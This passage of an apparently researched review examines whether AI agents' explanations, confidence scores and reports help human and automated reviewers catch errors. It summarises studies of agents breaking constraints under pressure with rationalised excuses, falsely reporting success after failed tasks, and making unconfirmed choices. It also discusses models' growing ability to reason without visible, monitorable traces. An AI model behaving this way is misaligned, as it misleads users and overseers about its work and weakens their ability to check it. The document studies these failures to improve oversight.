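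Szeider gives "I'm uncertain" as an example of a self-report but measured unpleasantness, not uncertainty. A comparable test of doubt would give the shopping agent a tool called "verify listing" that returns the same page again. If the agent then stopped mentioning the missing capacity, its stated doubt would depend on the tool's name rather than the evidence. Until someone runs such a test, a reviewer should give more weight to remarks that anyone can check against the page than to statements like "I feel less sure about this one".

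### Explanations under pressure

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) argues that agents' explanations become rationalisations when following the rules would mean failing the task. In one example, an AI travel agent must get a customer to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. After finding that every train arrives too late, it writes that it must put the customer's arrival first and book a flight as an exception. On such tasks, GPT-4o met 71% of its constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure.

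The evidence that the explanations changed is weaker. GPT-4o scored each model's reasoning from 0 to 5 on how openly it acknowledged a rule and how strongly it argued for breaking it. The published results give one score per model without separating low pressure from high, so they can't show that rationalisation increased with pressure. That claim rests mainly on examples. GPT-4o also gave itself the highest score among the ordinary agents, 4.6, yet it satisfied more constraints under high pressure than any of the others. Llama-3-70B scored 3.5, but its compliance fell only slightly under pressure, while Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and its compliance fell three times as much.

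The score doesn't measure faithfulness either. The travel agent's explanation could be an accurate account of why it booked the flight, even if it is a bad excuse. If so, a reviewer would want to read it before the booking goes through. An agent that broke the rule and wrote "this was the best available option" might get a low score while telling the reviewer much less.

### When the task requires written reasoning

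A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step calculation before it produces the next piece of text. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them, so the text must contain some of what produced the answer. This might be necessary for working out which of thirty combinations of products, vouchers and delivery charges is cheapest, but probably isn't for choosing between two card holders.

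Some evidence supports this argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to hide misbehaviour from a monitor when the task requires written reasoning, and by Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026), who calculated limits on how much a model can work out without writing. The file-locking experiments also support the argument, because the agents needed their reasoning and mostly acted on it. A requested report that comes after the action is the opposite case, because the agent didn't need it to choose the action.

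The reasoning an agent is required to state may be wrong or incomplete. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models often gave the right answer to school maths problems after writing invalid reasoning, and did so more often on harder problems, even though they had no incentive to hide anything. Presumably, some of the calculation that produced those answers did not appear in the written reasoning.

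Fewer tasks also now require models to write out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A developer can test whether an agent still needs its written reasoning by removing it and checking whether the agent's actions get worse. If they don't, the reasoning may still be accurate, but the task doesn't guarantee that.

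### Rerunning a step to test its alternatives

The alternatives in a report can be tested by repeating the step. Suppose the shopping agent clicked "Buy Now" and listed two alternatives. A tester restores the exact prompt from just before that step and has the model respond 100 times, without carrying out any of the actions. Again, the figures are only an illustration:

| Action | In the agent's list? | Times chosen |
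|---|---|---|
| Click "Buy Now" | The action taken | 85 |
| Go back to the second search result | Yes | 0 |
| Check the reviews | Yes | 0 |
| Search again for "twelve-card holder" | No | 15 |

The list misdescribes the actions that the agent had a real chance of taking. It includes two alternatives that never occur in the reruns and omits the only one that does. This mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. An action with probability p at each attempt has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of never appearing in n attempts. For p = 3% and n = 100, that is about 5%, so each listed alternative probably had less than a 3% chance. The new search, which the list omits, probably had a chance of between 9% and 23%. With only 20 reruns, an action with a 14% chance would still fail to appear about 5% of the time.

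But the agent may consider checking the reviews in every run and reject the idea each time, and its list would then be an honest account of its deliberation. The tester can read the reasoning traces from the reruns. If the reviews never appear in them, the agent probably added that alternative afterwards. The tester can also rerun the step from the end of the original trace instead of the beginning. If the model then always clicks "Buy Now", the new search was an option at the start of the step but not by the time the agent acted.

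The results of reruns also depend on how random the developer has made the model's choices. At the least random setting, all 100 reruns might be the same. Even with some randomness, a model may nearly always choose its top choice. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told models to choose between two actions with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 chose the more likely action in all 23,040 of its immediate answers. A serious second choice might therefore never appear in the reruns, and nobody should expect an alternative that the agent rates at 30% to appear in 30 of the 100.

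The test also doesn't show why the agent preferred one action. It needs a control in which another model looks at the same page and guesses what the agent might do. If those guesses match the reruns as well as the agent's own list does, the list reflects the agent's knowledge of shopping rather than of itself.

No published study appears to have run this test on the alternatives an agent reports. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) used number sequences with several valid continuations to test whether models can name the other answers they give a high probability. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behavior with what they do in repeated trials, but those predictions are about how likely a model is to take a particular action, not which options it had at a given step.

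The closest experiment, in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025), used factual questions. Models answered each question 50 times and were separately asked to summarise all the answers they might give. To score a summary, the researchers removed a word from a fresh answer and had another model guess it, once from the summary and once from the 50 answers. The closer the two sets of guesses, the better the summary. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-72B, multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

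| Text used as the summary | Score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 91 |
| Summary of possible answers | 94 |
| Summary after reasoning about possible answers | 96 |
| Summary of 20 answers the model had actually given | 84 |

Asking the model to describe its range of answers worked no better than taking a single answer, and most of the other models gave similar results, including those trained to reason. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned first, its summary offered several possibilities for 36% of questions even though its sampled answers all agreed. Still, by one measure, 74% of the summaries written after reasoning included the true answer, compared with 71% of single answers. A list of alternatives can therefore be worth checking even when it poorly describes what the model would do.

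The last row of the table also suggests a better way to list the alternatives. Summaries of ten sampled answers were almost as good as summaries of twenty, so the harness could have the agent propose its next action ten times, carry out one proposal, and record the others as the alternatives. This would take more compute than asking the agent for alternatives, but the agent would actually have proposed every alternative in the record.

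## Whether reports help people catch errors

A report that makes reviewers accept more of an agent's actions, both right and wrong, saves time but doesn't help them catch errors. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people accept right and wrong work. Most have done this with single answers from a language model, and only a few have studied people supervising an agent.

### Arguments for and against an answer

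Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge whether DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a reasoning trace, had correctly answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who mostly couldn't solve such problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

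There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing only the problem and the answer.

Palod and colleagues focus on "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A reviewer may care more about how many of the wrong answers get through. People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3% of all answers, and 47.3% of those they accepted were wrong. Since half of all the answers were wrong,

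share of wrong answers accepted = 0.573 × 0.473 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 54%

The table gives this share for each group, along with the share of right answers accepted and the percentage of all judgements that were correct.

| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
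| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures separate the kinds of explanation less clearly than their conclusion does. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers that people accepted was 6 percentage points with the answer alone and at least 15 points with every kind of explanation. The gap was 21 points with either the full trace or the two-sided arguments, and people judged answers correctly equally often with those two. Summaries and two-sided arguments both led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did.

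The samples are also too small to support the conclusion. Judging by the percentages, people accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers with two-sided arguments and 52 of 96 with the answer alone. That difference is about one standard error, even before allowing for each person having made several judgements. With one-sided arguments, people accepted 58 of 100 wrong answers, and the difference between that and two-sided arguments could also be chance. There is somewhat stronger evidence that one-sided arguments and traces led people to accept more right answers, since each increase was about two standard errors. Two-sided arguments are a promising way to make people reject more wrong answers, but this experiment doesn't establish that they work or that they work better than a full trace.

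The arguments against an answer weren't always informative either. In one published example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for part of the calculation, but R1 had made none of them. An agent that must list concerns at every step could likewise list mistakes it hasn't made.

People's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped them judge answers. They said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though DeepSeek V3 wrote those arguments without access to R1's reasoning. They said the same of 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted the answer 36% of the time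 and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Asking users whether they like an agent's reports mostly measures how plausible the reports are, not whether they help anyone catch errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

A larger experiment found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

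| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, which is probably why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no explanation or sources. Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, although people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the sources' benefit.

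Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and Kim and colleagues didn't assign the inconsistencies at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

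Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit. They gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Students saw its answer alone or with one kind of support. Here, an error counts as corrected only if the student rejected the AI's answer and picked the right one.

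| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Stated probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, students scored higher than the AI's own 60%. They corrected 38 of 80 errors, still less than half, compared with 22 of 80 without support. The difference is substantial for groups of 20, but all 80 chances involved the same four questions, so a few unusually revealing explanations could account for much of it.

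The content of the explanations probably helped. Cohen and colleagues had asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, not just a defence of its choice. A student could read its description of a rejected option and realise that this option was right. Similarly, a customer who reads the sample report on the card holder can see that the $39 alternative is the better choice.

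Students could also check the explanations against the passage and options in front of them. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't verify the answers. Kim and colleagues' participants could look up facts only through the links, but anyone could compare two population figures in the same paragraph. Explanations seem to help most when they direct people to something they can check.

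Cohen and colleagues' experiments with picture puzzles fit this account. In one, 27 students chose the missing panel in a pattern, saw the AI's answer and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the picture. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation barely changed their accuracy (48.8%) but made them more confident. In another experiment, with 20 people per group, those who read verbal explanations corrected 16.2% of errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities. That difference could be due to chance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models.

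How the studies counted corrections doesn't explain their disagreement. Kim and colleagues' questions had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer gave the right one. By this measure, explanations without sources reduced corrections from 21.8% to 17.2%. The AI's error rate can't explain much either, since it was 40% in Cohen and colleagues' experiment and 50% in the other two.

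Error rates matter when a developer applies these results to an agent that is usually right. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, five of them wrong, and reviewers respond at the rates Palod and colleagues measured.

| Report | Errors caught | Right actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Argument for the action | 2.1 of 5 | 25 of 95 |
| Arguments for and against | 2.7 of 5 | 31 of 95 |
| Full reasoning trace | 2.3 of 5 | 24 of 95 |

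Reviewers catch about half an error more with the two-sided report than with the one-sided one, but they also reject six more correct actions. That trade-off could be worthwhile for bank transfers but probably not for card holders. Real reviewers would accept more actions if they knew that errors were rare, and would probably miss more of the errors as a result.

### Flaws that readers miss

Readers notice false or contradictory statements more easily than omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one case, consisting of a picture with a description of a situation, an AI's moral judgement of it and the reasoning behind that judgement. The researchers had planted one flaw in the reasoning in some cases and left it intact in others. Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

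| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a necessary step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers reported errors about 4.5 times as often when the reasoning contained a contradiction as when it was sound, but only 2.5 times as often when it left something out. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning from six models that process images and text. The readers were looking for errors because the researchers had asked about them, so someone who skims an agent's report may notice fewer.

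A shopping agent asked to find a card holder that fits twelve cards might praise the leather, colour and price in its report but never mention the twelve-card requirement. Nothing in the report is false, and a customer who has forgotten the original request might think it complete. Instructing the agent to state what information is missing could help with such omissions, but only if the agent notices them.

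In Park and colleagues' statistical model, confident wording such as "clearly" or "without doubt" reduced the odds that readers would report an error by about 39% relative to neutral wording. That would lower a 50% chance of reporting an error to 38%. The estimate also covers reasoning without flaws, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports. Confident wording hardly changed people's trust or their agreement with the AI's judgement. The more readers agreed with that judgement, the less often they reported a flaw in the reasoning. A customer who already likes the $34 holder may therefore read the justification for it less critically.

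### Confidence scores shown to people

A confidence score takes less time to read than a paragraph, but people don't always know how to use it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, had laypeople judge whether photographs of skin showed cancer, then see an AI's suggestion and reconsider. The AI was right on 12 of the 15 images. Participants saw either no confidence score, the AI's raw score, a score adjusted to match its past accuracy, or the adjusted score expressed as a frequency among similar cases.

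The adjusted percentage was no more useful than the raw one, but the frequency helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and made them less inclined to stick with their first judgement. Cao and colleagues describe mixed results in their review of earlier research. In one experiment, changing the displayed confidence from below 30% to above 70% had little effect on how much people relied on the AI. In another, frequencies improved people's trust in the AI's suggestions without making their decisions more accurate.

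Reporting confidence as a frequency requires a record of past results. In the earlier example of ten shopping runs, the agent stated a confidence of 0.7 three times and failed each time. A customer would learn far more from "None of the last three purchases at this confidence succeeded" than from "70% confident", although three purchases are a small sample.

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, seeing the probabilities ChatGPT-5 gave for each option did not help students answer LSAT questions better overall. These students corrected more of the AI's errors than students who saw only its answer, but they also accepted fewer of its right answers. ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong options, so even a careful reader would have struggled to use them.

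The picture puzzle results suggest that people may not make full use of an AI's probabilities even when they are informative. Participants who saw the probabilities solved 60.5% of the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple rule to the same people's responses. The rule used the AI's answer if the AI's first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. It would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles. The researchers set the threshold before examining how people performed, but they didn't test the rule on a new group.

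### People supervising agents

With agents, it is harder to tell whether reports help people catch errors, because people also watch, question and correct the work. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an Excel agent that divides a task into steps and pauses after each one. It explains what it did and why, shows the formula and the cells involved, and lets the user ask questions or change that step. Sixteen people used both PISTA and a version that did the whole task at once and then summarised the result.

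Users completed 53% of the task requirements with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without it, but these counts include problems that the tool pointed out. Sabouri and colleagues don't report a significant difference in either result. The clearest gain was in users' understanding of what the agent had done, which they explained with significantly more relevant detail when they used PISTA.

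Users also trusted PISTA more, which isn't clearly a benefit when success barely changed. One said this trust made thorough checking feel less necessary, but others described errors they would have missed without the step-by-step account. Both effects are plausible, and in a group of 16 they could easily have cancelled out.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied where supervision fails by having 36 programmers each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a defect that the check didn't catch. The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions.

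The programmers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In the other 43, they usually believed they had succeeded, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table follows all 71 tasks through the main route to a fix. Programmers fixed two more defects in other ways.

| What the programmer did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the automatic test required | 65 |
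| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The largest loss came when programmers had to decide what to test. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it.

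A warning such as "I'm not sure I've handled refunds correctly" might have led more programmers to that test, but "edge cases may remain" probably wouldn't have. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests where a specific warning would be useful, but it can't show how much one would help, because they didn't vary what the agent reported. A warning wouldn't be enough for everyone, since in five tasks programmers produced evidence that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

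*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people supervise a web agent on sites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked box that shares personal data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. One panel showed the agent's plan in text and another showed its actions. Viewers could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

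Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped people avoid the manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, but their results show an improvement in ten, ties in four and a decline in two. Each figure is based on only about ten people. The comparison also does not separate the supervisors' contribution from the agent's. In an earlier part of the study, the agent, Operator, avoided eleven of the designs without supervision and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors were slightly less likely than people working alone to report noticing a manipulation, and several looked only at the product the agent selected.

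Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why Operator made its choices. One assumed that Operator had picked a product because it was the cheapest. This is a good argument for giving reasons, but not long ones. Another participant wanted the agent to highlight the important terms rather than display "a long article". A third wanted to see the three best options and choose between them. These are individual preferences, not measured effects, but a short comparison of options is close to what helped the LSAT students.

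### Reading a report and being able to intervene

A report can reveal an error too late for anyone to prevent it. A customer who reads about the missing capacity before the agent pays can stop the purchase. After payment, the report only helps with the return.

PISTA's users received explanations and control together, so it is unclear which helped. Fifteen of the 16 used the branching feature, which let them try another version of a step and compare results, while ten used the explanations. This hints that control helped more, but the explanations may have prompted people to try other versions. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people could stop the agent but often didn't know its reasons. The experiments by Palod, Kim and Cohen and their colleagues varied what people read, but participants judged a finished answer rather than steering the work.

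A pause might help people catch errors even without a report. Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which slowing people's decisions, or delaying the AI's suggestion, made people rely less on wrong advice. An agent that stops after each step gives its user time to look at the page.

Researchers could separate these effects by assigning reviewers to four groups, with or without reports and with or without the power to change the agent's next action. All four groups would need the same pause at every step. Reports help people detect errors if reviewers who read them notice more wrong steps, even when they can't intervene. The power to intervene has a separate benefit if reviewers who have it get better results than reviewers who notice just as many errors but can't intervene.

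### Reading a report at every step

Reports that help with one decision may become a burden when an agent makes fifty. At 150 tokens each, fifty reports come to roughly 5,600 words, which takes more than 20 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Few customers would spend that long supervising the purchase of a $34 card holder.

People who tried an early version of PISTA said that too many small steps felt verbose and interrupted their work, while large steps were hard to check. Sabouri and colleagues therefore made PISTA pause only when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. They didn't compare this with pausing after every small operation, so the evidence for their compromise comes from interviews with eight people, not from how many errors people caught.

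Reviewers may also check less because the agent keeps succeeding, even if they aren't tired. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person described checking an AI system's work carefully at first, then leaving it alone once it seemed reliable. Similarly, programmers in the experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

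Over the whole session, however, programmers improved, fixing 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They saw their results between the two rounds, and their checks were then better targeted but not more frequent. Six tasks with feedback are a weak test of fatigue, but they show that supervision doesn't have to get worse with repetition. Feedback on missed errors may help a reviewer more than another explanation from the agent.

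A developer can have the agent write a report at every step without showing each one to a person. People supervising Operator almost always examined an action when the system explicitly asked them to confirm it, for example before placing an order, but otherwise tended to accept what it did. If the system asked for confirmation at every step, people might start approving those requests automatically too.

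Lin and colleagues found that agents were often highly confident when they made their first mistake, so stated confidence is a risky way to choose which reports to show. Choosing by the consequences of an action is more dependable. The harness could let the shopping agent search and open pages freely, then show the customer a report before the agent pays. The report should include any unresolved doubts from earlier steps, since the agent may have noted "the page doesn't give a capacity" ten steps before the purchase.

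To test whether reading a report at every step tires reviewers, researchers could place errors early, midway and late in long runs. One group would read a report at every step, another would read reports only before consequential actions, and a third would read none. If reading every report is tiring, the first group should catch fewer late errors than early ones, and its decline should be steeper than in the other groups. Errors would also need to be rare, because reviewers who find a mistake every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than most users of a good agent do.

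## What recorded runs and automated reviewers show

Logs of agents at work show which errors a request for reports would have to prevent, and how many of those errors agents correct without being asked. Many logs also include the agent's final account of its work, which researchers can compare with what it did.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors. They counted an error as corrected if the agent later undid it or found a way around it without outside help, even if the task failed. In one run, an agent that should have entered "SEA" as the departure airport on an airline's website typed it into the browser's address bar. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. Other errors included using a wrong file path, but the paper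 doesn't count each kind, so readers can't tell from it which are most common.

| Model and tasks | Runs | Errors | Corrected by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5, websites | 273 | 201 | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as the older Claude model and corrected a larger share of them, so it left a third as many uncorrected. The correction rate on websites may be low partly because the logs had no screenshots that could confirm a correction.

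When agents corrected an error, they had usually shown signs of noticing it about one step after it began. This figure can't show how long uncorrected errors went unnoticed. In 172 of the 725 corrections, the agent gave no visible sign of noticing the error. Corrections typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, although the slowest took 78.

These rates are a reason not to interrupt an agent at every error. On desktop tasks, 55% of the interruptions would be for errors the agent was going to correct anyway. If the reviewer waits two steps, the agent will already have made about half of those corrections, and the share of remaining errors that it won't correct rises from 45% to about 62%. Waiting does not help when an error takes effect immediately, such as clicking "Buy Now" on the wrong card holder.

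Duan and colleagues also trained a program to predict, from the last five steps up to an error, whether the agent would correct it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the program identified 64% of the errors that persisted, and 72% of its warnings were right. Out of 100 errors, 34 of which persist, it would flag about 30, including 22 of the 34. A language model without this training identified 57%, and its warnings were right equally often. But both were given the step that contained the error, which a real reviewer would have to find first.

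Uncorrected errors seem to matter most. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected every error, 18% when they corrected some and 21% when they corrected none. Requested reports would therefore be most useful if agents expressed more doubt when making the errors they later fail to correct. Duan and colleagues didn't measure this, and in earlier experiments agents stated high confidence even when making their first mistake.

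### Options the agent never listed

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated customers who are honest but hard to serve. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the customer's instructions and kept versions that made the agent fail more often while the task remained possible. GPT-5.4's average score fell by 6 to 34 percentage points across 12 kinds of task. When people checked 150 of the failures, they judged the task fair in 148 and found a specific error by the agent in 143.

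Xie and colleagues compared 139 failed runs with successful runs on the same tasks. One of the six failure types they defined is "incomplete option enumeration", in which the agent takes the first workable option, or acts on a record it hasn't clearly identified, without going through the alternatives. The shopping agent would fail this way if it bought the first black leather card holder under $40 without opening the page for the one with fourteen slots. This failure was prominent when customers revealed their requirements one at a time.

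As Xie and colleagues note, the 139 pairs are a diagnostic sample and can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. The pairs include only tasks where the agent succeeded with the usual simulated customer and failed with the difficult one, and they exclude cases where the two automated judges disagreed about the failure.

Requests for alternatives usually ask which ones the agent considered, which doesn't address the problem here, because the agent failed to consider them. An agent that has seen one page of search results can only list products from that page or invent others. If the customer mentions the twelve cards after the agent has made its list, the list is also out of date. A more promising instruction would tell the agent to look up every option that meets the requirements before taking an irreversible action, and to do so again whenever the customer adds a requirement.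 Xie and colleagues diagnosed the failure but did not compare such remedies.

An agent can also disclose one assumption but not the one that makes its work fail. In another of their examples, a customer wanted a program that describes the weather from the temperature and wind speed. The agent asked in a single message about the units and the cut-offs for words such as "cold" and "breezy", but the customer answered only about the units. The agent then made up its own cut-offs. It wrote in the code that it was assuming Fahrenheit and miles per hour, but the program failed because it returned "freezing with a light breeze" where the customer's rules required "cold and gentle".

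### Reports of success after failure

An airline's agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked for such false reports in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs with eight models. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming success. In another 21%, the closing message was ambiguous.

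The share of failures that came with a false report ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Qwen's reasoning traces often contained arguments that the action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had. Asking such a model to justify its actions might only produce more of these arguments.

False reports made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. For example, a customer whose phone still had no signal could say so before the agent ended the conversation. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but telecom was the only setting with such a check, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

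If agents claimed success in all 8,146 successful runs, about 7% of their claims were false. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) found a far higher rate on harder work with newer models. It gave coding agents chains of 5 to 15 requests, each with a budget of two to four hours, and the agents had to build on their own earlier code. The table compares how often the agents' work failed overall with how often it failed when they reported it complete and named no shortcoming.

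| Model | All requests | Reported complete, no shortcoming named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) examined nine coding models working as agents that design objects with CAD software. Overall, 43% of their claims to have completed a request were true, a measure the paper calls "claim precision". The agents reported no gaps on 73% of the requests they completed correctly and 52% of those they failed, so a clean report was only weak evidence of success. Reports from the two Claude models were more informative. These models named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failures, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

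Asking agents to state uncertainties might lead them to admit problems in some reports that would otherwise mention none, but admitting a problem doesn't fix it. In 26% of failures, agents named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Others saw evidence of a defect and explained it away. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation specified 0, accepted this because the code it had inherited did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

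A developer could have another model check these reports, but an agent's account can sway automated judges when they don't check it against the record. In Advani's tests, none of five judge models exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false reports of success from true ones. A simple classifier trained on runs with known outcomes reached 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of its flags were false alarms. Its AUROC fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, so a developer would need labelled examples from each new setting.

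### Choices that the user didn't get to make

Some agents complete the task but make a choice along the way that the user would have wanted to make. For example, an agent cleaning up after a session might delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether automated reviewers can find such choices in software projects. One part uses 100 real sessions in which a user later objected to something a coding agent had done. The reviewer sees the log up to just before the objection and must name the decision that most needed the user's confirmation, citing one or two log entries as evidence.

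With the raw log, the eight reviewer models cited at least one of the right entries in 34% to 55% of sessions. Sun and colleagues then used a program to group the entries, so that each of the user's demands appeared with the agent's actions and its response. All eight models improved, to between 37% and 61%. With the raw logs, three of the reviewers did worse on longer sessions, averaging 67% in the shortest third and 42% in the longest. A paragraph of explanation at every step would make logs longer still, which might make it harder for reviewers to find the choices being explained.

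In a separate test, three reviewers had to decide whether a session contained any choice worth raising. Half of the 100 sessions did.

| Reviewer and log | Alarms when there was such a choice | Alarms when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, grouped | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, grouped | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw | 46% | 36% |
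| GLM-5.3, grouped | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm almost every time, so its alarms were nearly useless. GLM-5.3 raised less than half as many false alarms with the grouped log as with the raw one, the only change in the table that chance wouldn't easily explain. If one session in ten contained such a choice, GLM-5.3's alarms would be right about 12% of the time with the raw log and 27% with the grouped one.

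Better access to evidence doesn't guarantee a better judgement. Sun and colleagues examined the three reviewers' failures on the 100 real sessions and found that the reviewer had access to the relevant entries every time. In another part of the benchmark, the researchers altered programs so that they no longer matched their documentation but still passed their tests. Grouping the evidence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code from 0.43 to 0.57, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

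An agent that reports its own choices could save the reviewer this search. If the shopping agent wrote "I chose the cheaper holder over one with a confirmed capacity", the customer could object before the agent paid. But the agent would have to recognise that it had made a choice the customer cares about, and the automated reviewers also had difficulty recognising such choices.

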